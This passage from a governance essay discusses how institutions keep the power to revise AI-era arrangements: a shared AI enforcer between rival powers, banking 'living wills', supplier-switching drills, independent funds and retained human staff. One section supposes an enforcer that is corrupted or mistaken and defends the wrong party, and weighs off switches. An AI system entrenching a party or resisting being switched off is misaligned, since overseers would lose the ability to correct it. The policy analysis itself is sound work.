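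The enforcer also has to keep up with the powers' growth. If it starts out as strong as either power, and both double their strength every year while it stays the same, it will have only 1/32 of either's strength after five years. To prevent this, the powers would have to give it a fixed share of their growth, and they could weaken it by hiding some of that growth.

Moorhouse also considers partial mergers, in which the powers centralize functions that they currently duplicate, as EU members did with trade policy. Goldstein and Salib propose that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Such mergers would make it harder for a power to leave, although it could secretly rebuild what it had handed over. Moorhouse thinks governments could combine these methods, but leaders may consider the most promising ones too strange and untested to rely on.

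### Practice, money and people

Smaller institutions can keep their revision rights usable by more ordinary means, such as practice. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to write "living wills", plans for how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. In 2016, regulators found five of these plans not credible and made the banks improve them, without waiting for a bank to fail.

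A board could plan how to replace its chief executive, and an agency could move a tenth of its work to another AI supplier for a month each year. The exercise should involve real work and authority, since a plan on paper would not reveal, for example, that the new supplier cannot read the old one's files. Even a real exercise may fail to test the hardest part, because people who cooperate with a drill may resist an actual revision.

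Independent money is useful for the same reason. The OpenAI Foundation can now remove the company's directors, but most of its wealth is OpenAI shares. If removing them cut the company's value by a fifth, the foundation would lose $26 billion at the October 2025 valuation. It could reduce this conflict of interest by selling some shares and putting the proceeds into a fund with no stake in AI companies, though it would give up part of any future gains. A smaller reserve could pay for lawyers, temporary staff and rented computing power during a dispute.

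Institutions also need people who can do the work if they switch an AI system off. Such skills fade when nobody uses them. The US Navy stopped teaching navigation by the stars as satellite navigation spread, then resumed in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. If an agency has 1,000 specialists and replaces none of the 10% who leave each year, it will have about 350 after ten years.

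Human specialists may not be able to match the AI system, but they do not need to. If a tax office's staff could keep it running at half speed for six months without the system, the government would have time to find another supplier. Paying people to practise work that machines do better will look wasteful in every year without a crisis, and managers would be tempted to cut it from the agency's ordinary budget, so legislators should fund it separately.

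### Protecting the right without entrenching its holder

Protecting a right to revise can go too far. Finnveden and colleagues list goals that AI systems could preserve over very long periods, including making future decisions democratically and always doing what one group would have wanted. An enforcer built for the first goal would need much the same abilities as one built for the second. If its designers made a mistake, or one side corrupted it, the enforcer could defend the wrong party.

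An off switch does not fully solve this. If either power can switch the enforcer off, a power that wants to cheat will switch it off first. If both have to agree, the power that benefits from a mistake will refuse, just as any permanent member of the Security Council can refuse to ratify limits on its own veto. The two powers might also agree to use the enforcer against everyone else. They could let a panel of other countries suspend it for up to 90 days while inspectors investigate, but each power would then have a reason to bribe or threaten the panel.

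Giving the enforcer a narrower task would limit the damage. It could guarantee that a scheduled vote takes place and that its result takes effect, without defending any particular division of resources. It would still have to judge whether the vote was fair, so the powers could first let it enforce something minor, such as a limit on satellite launches, and give it more authority only after it had ruled against each of them and both had complied.
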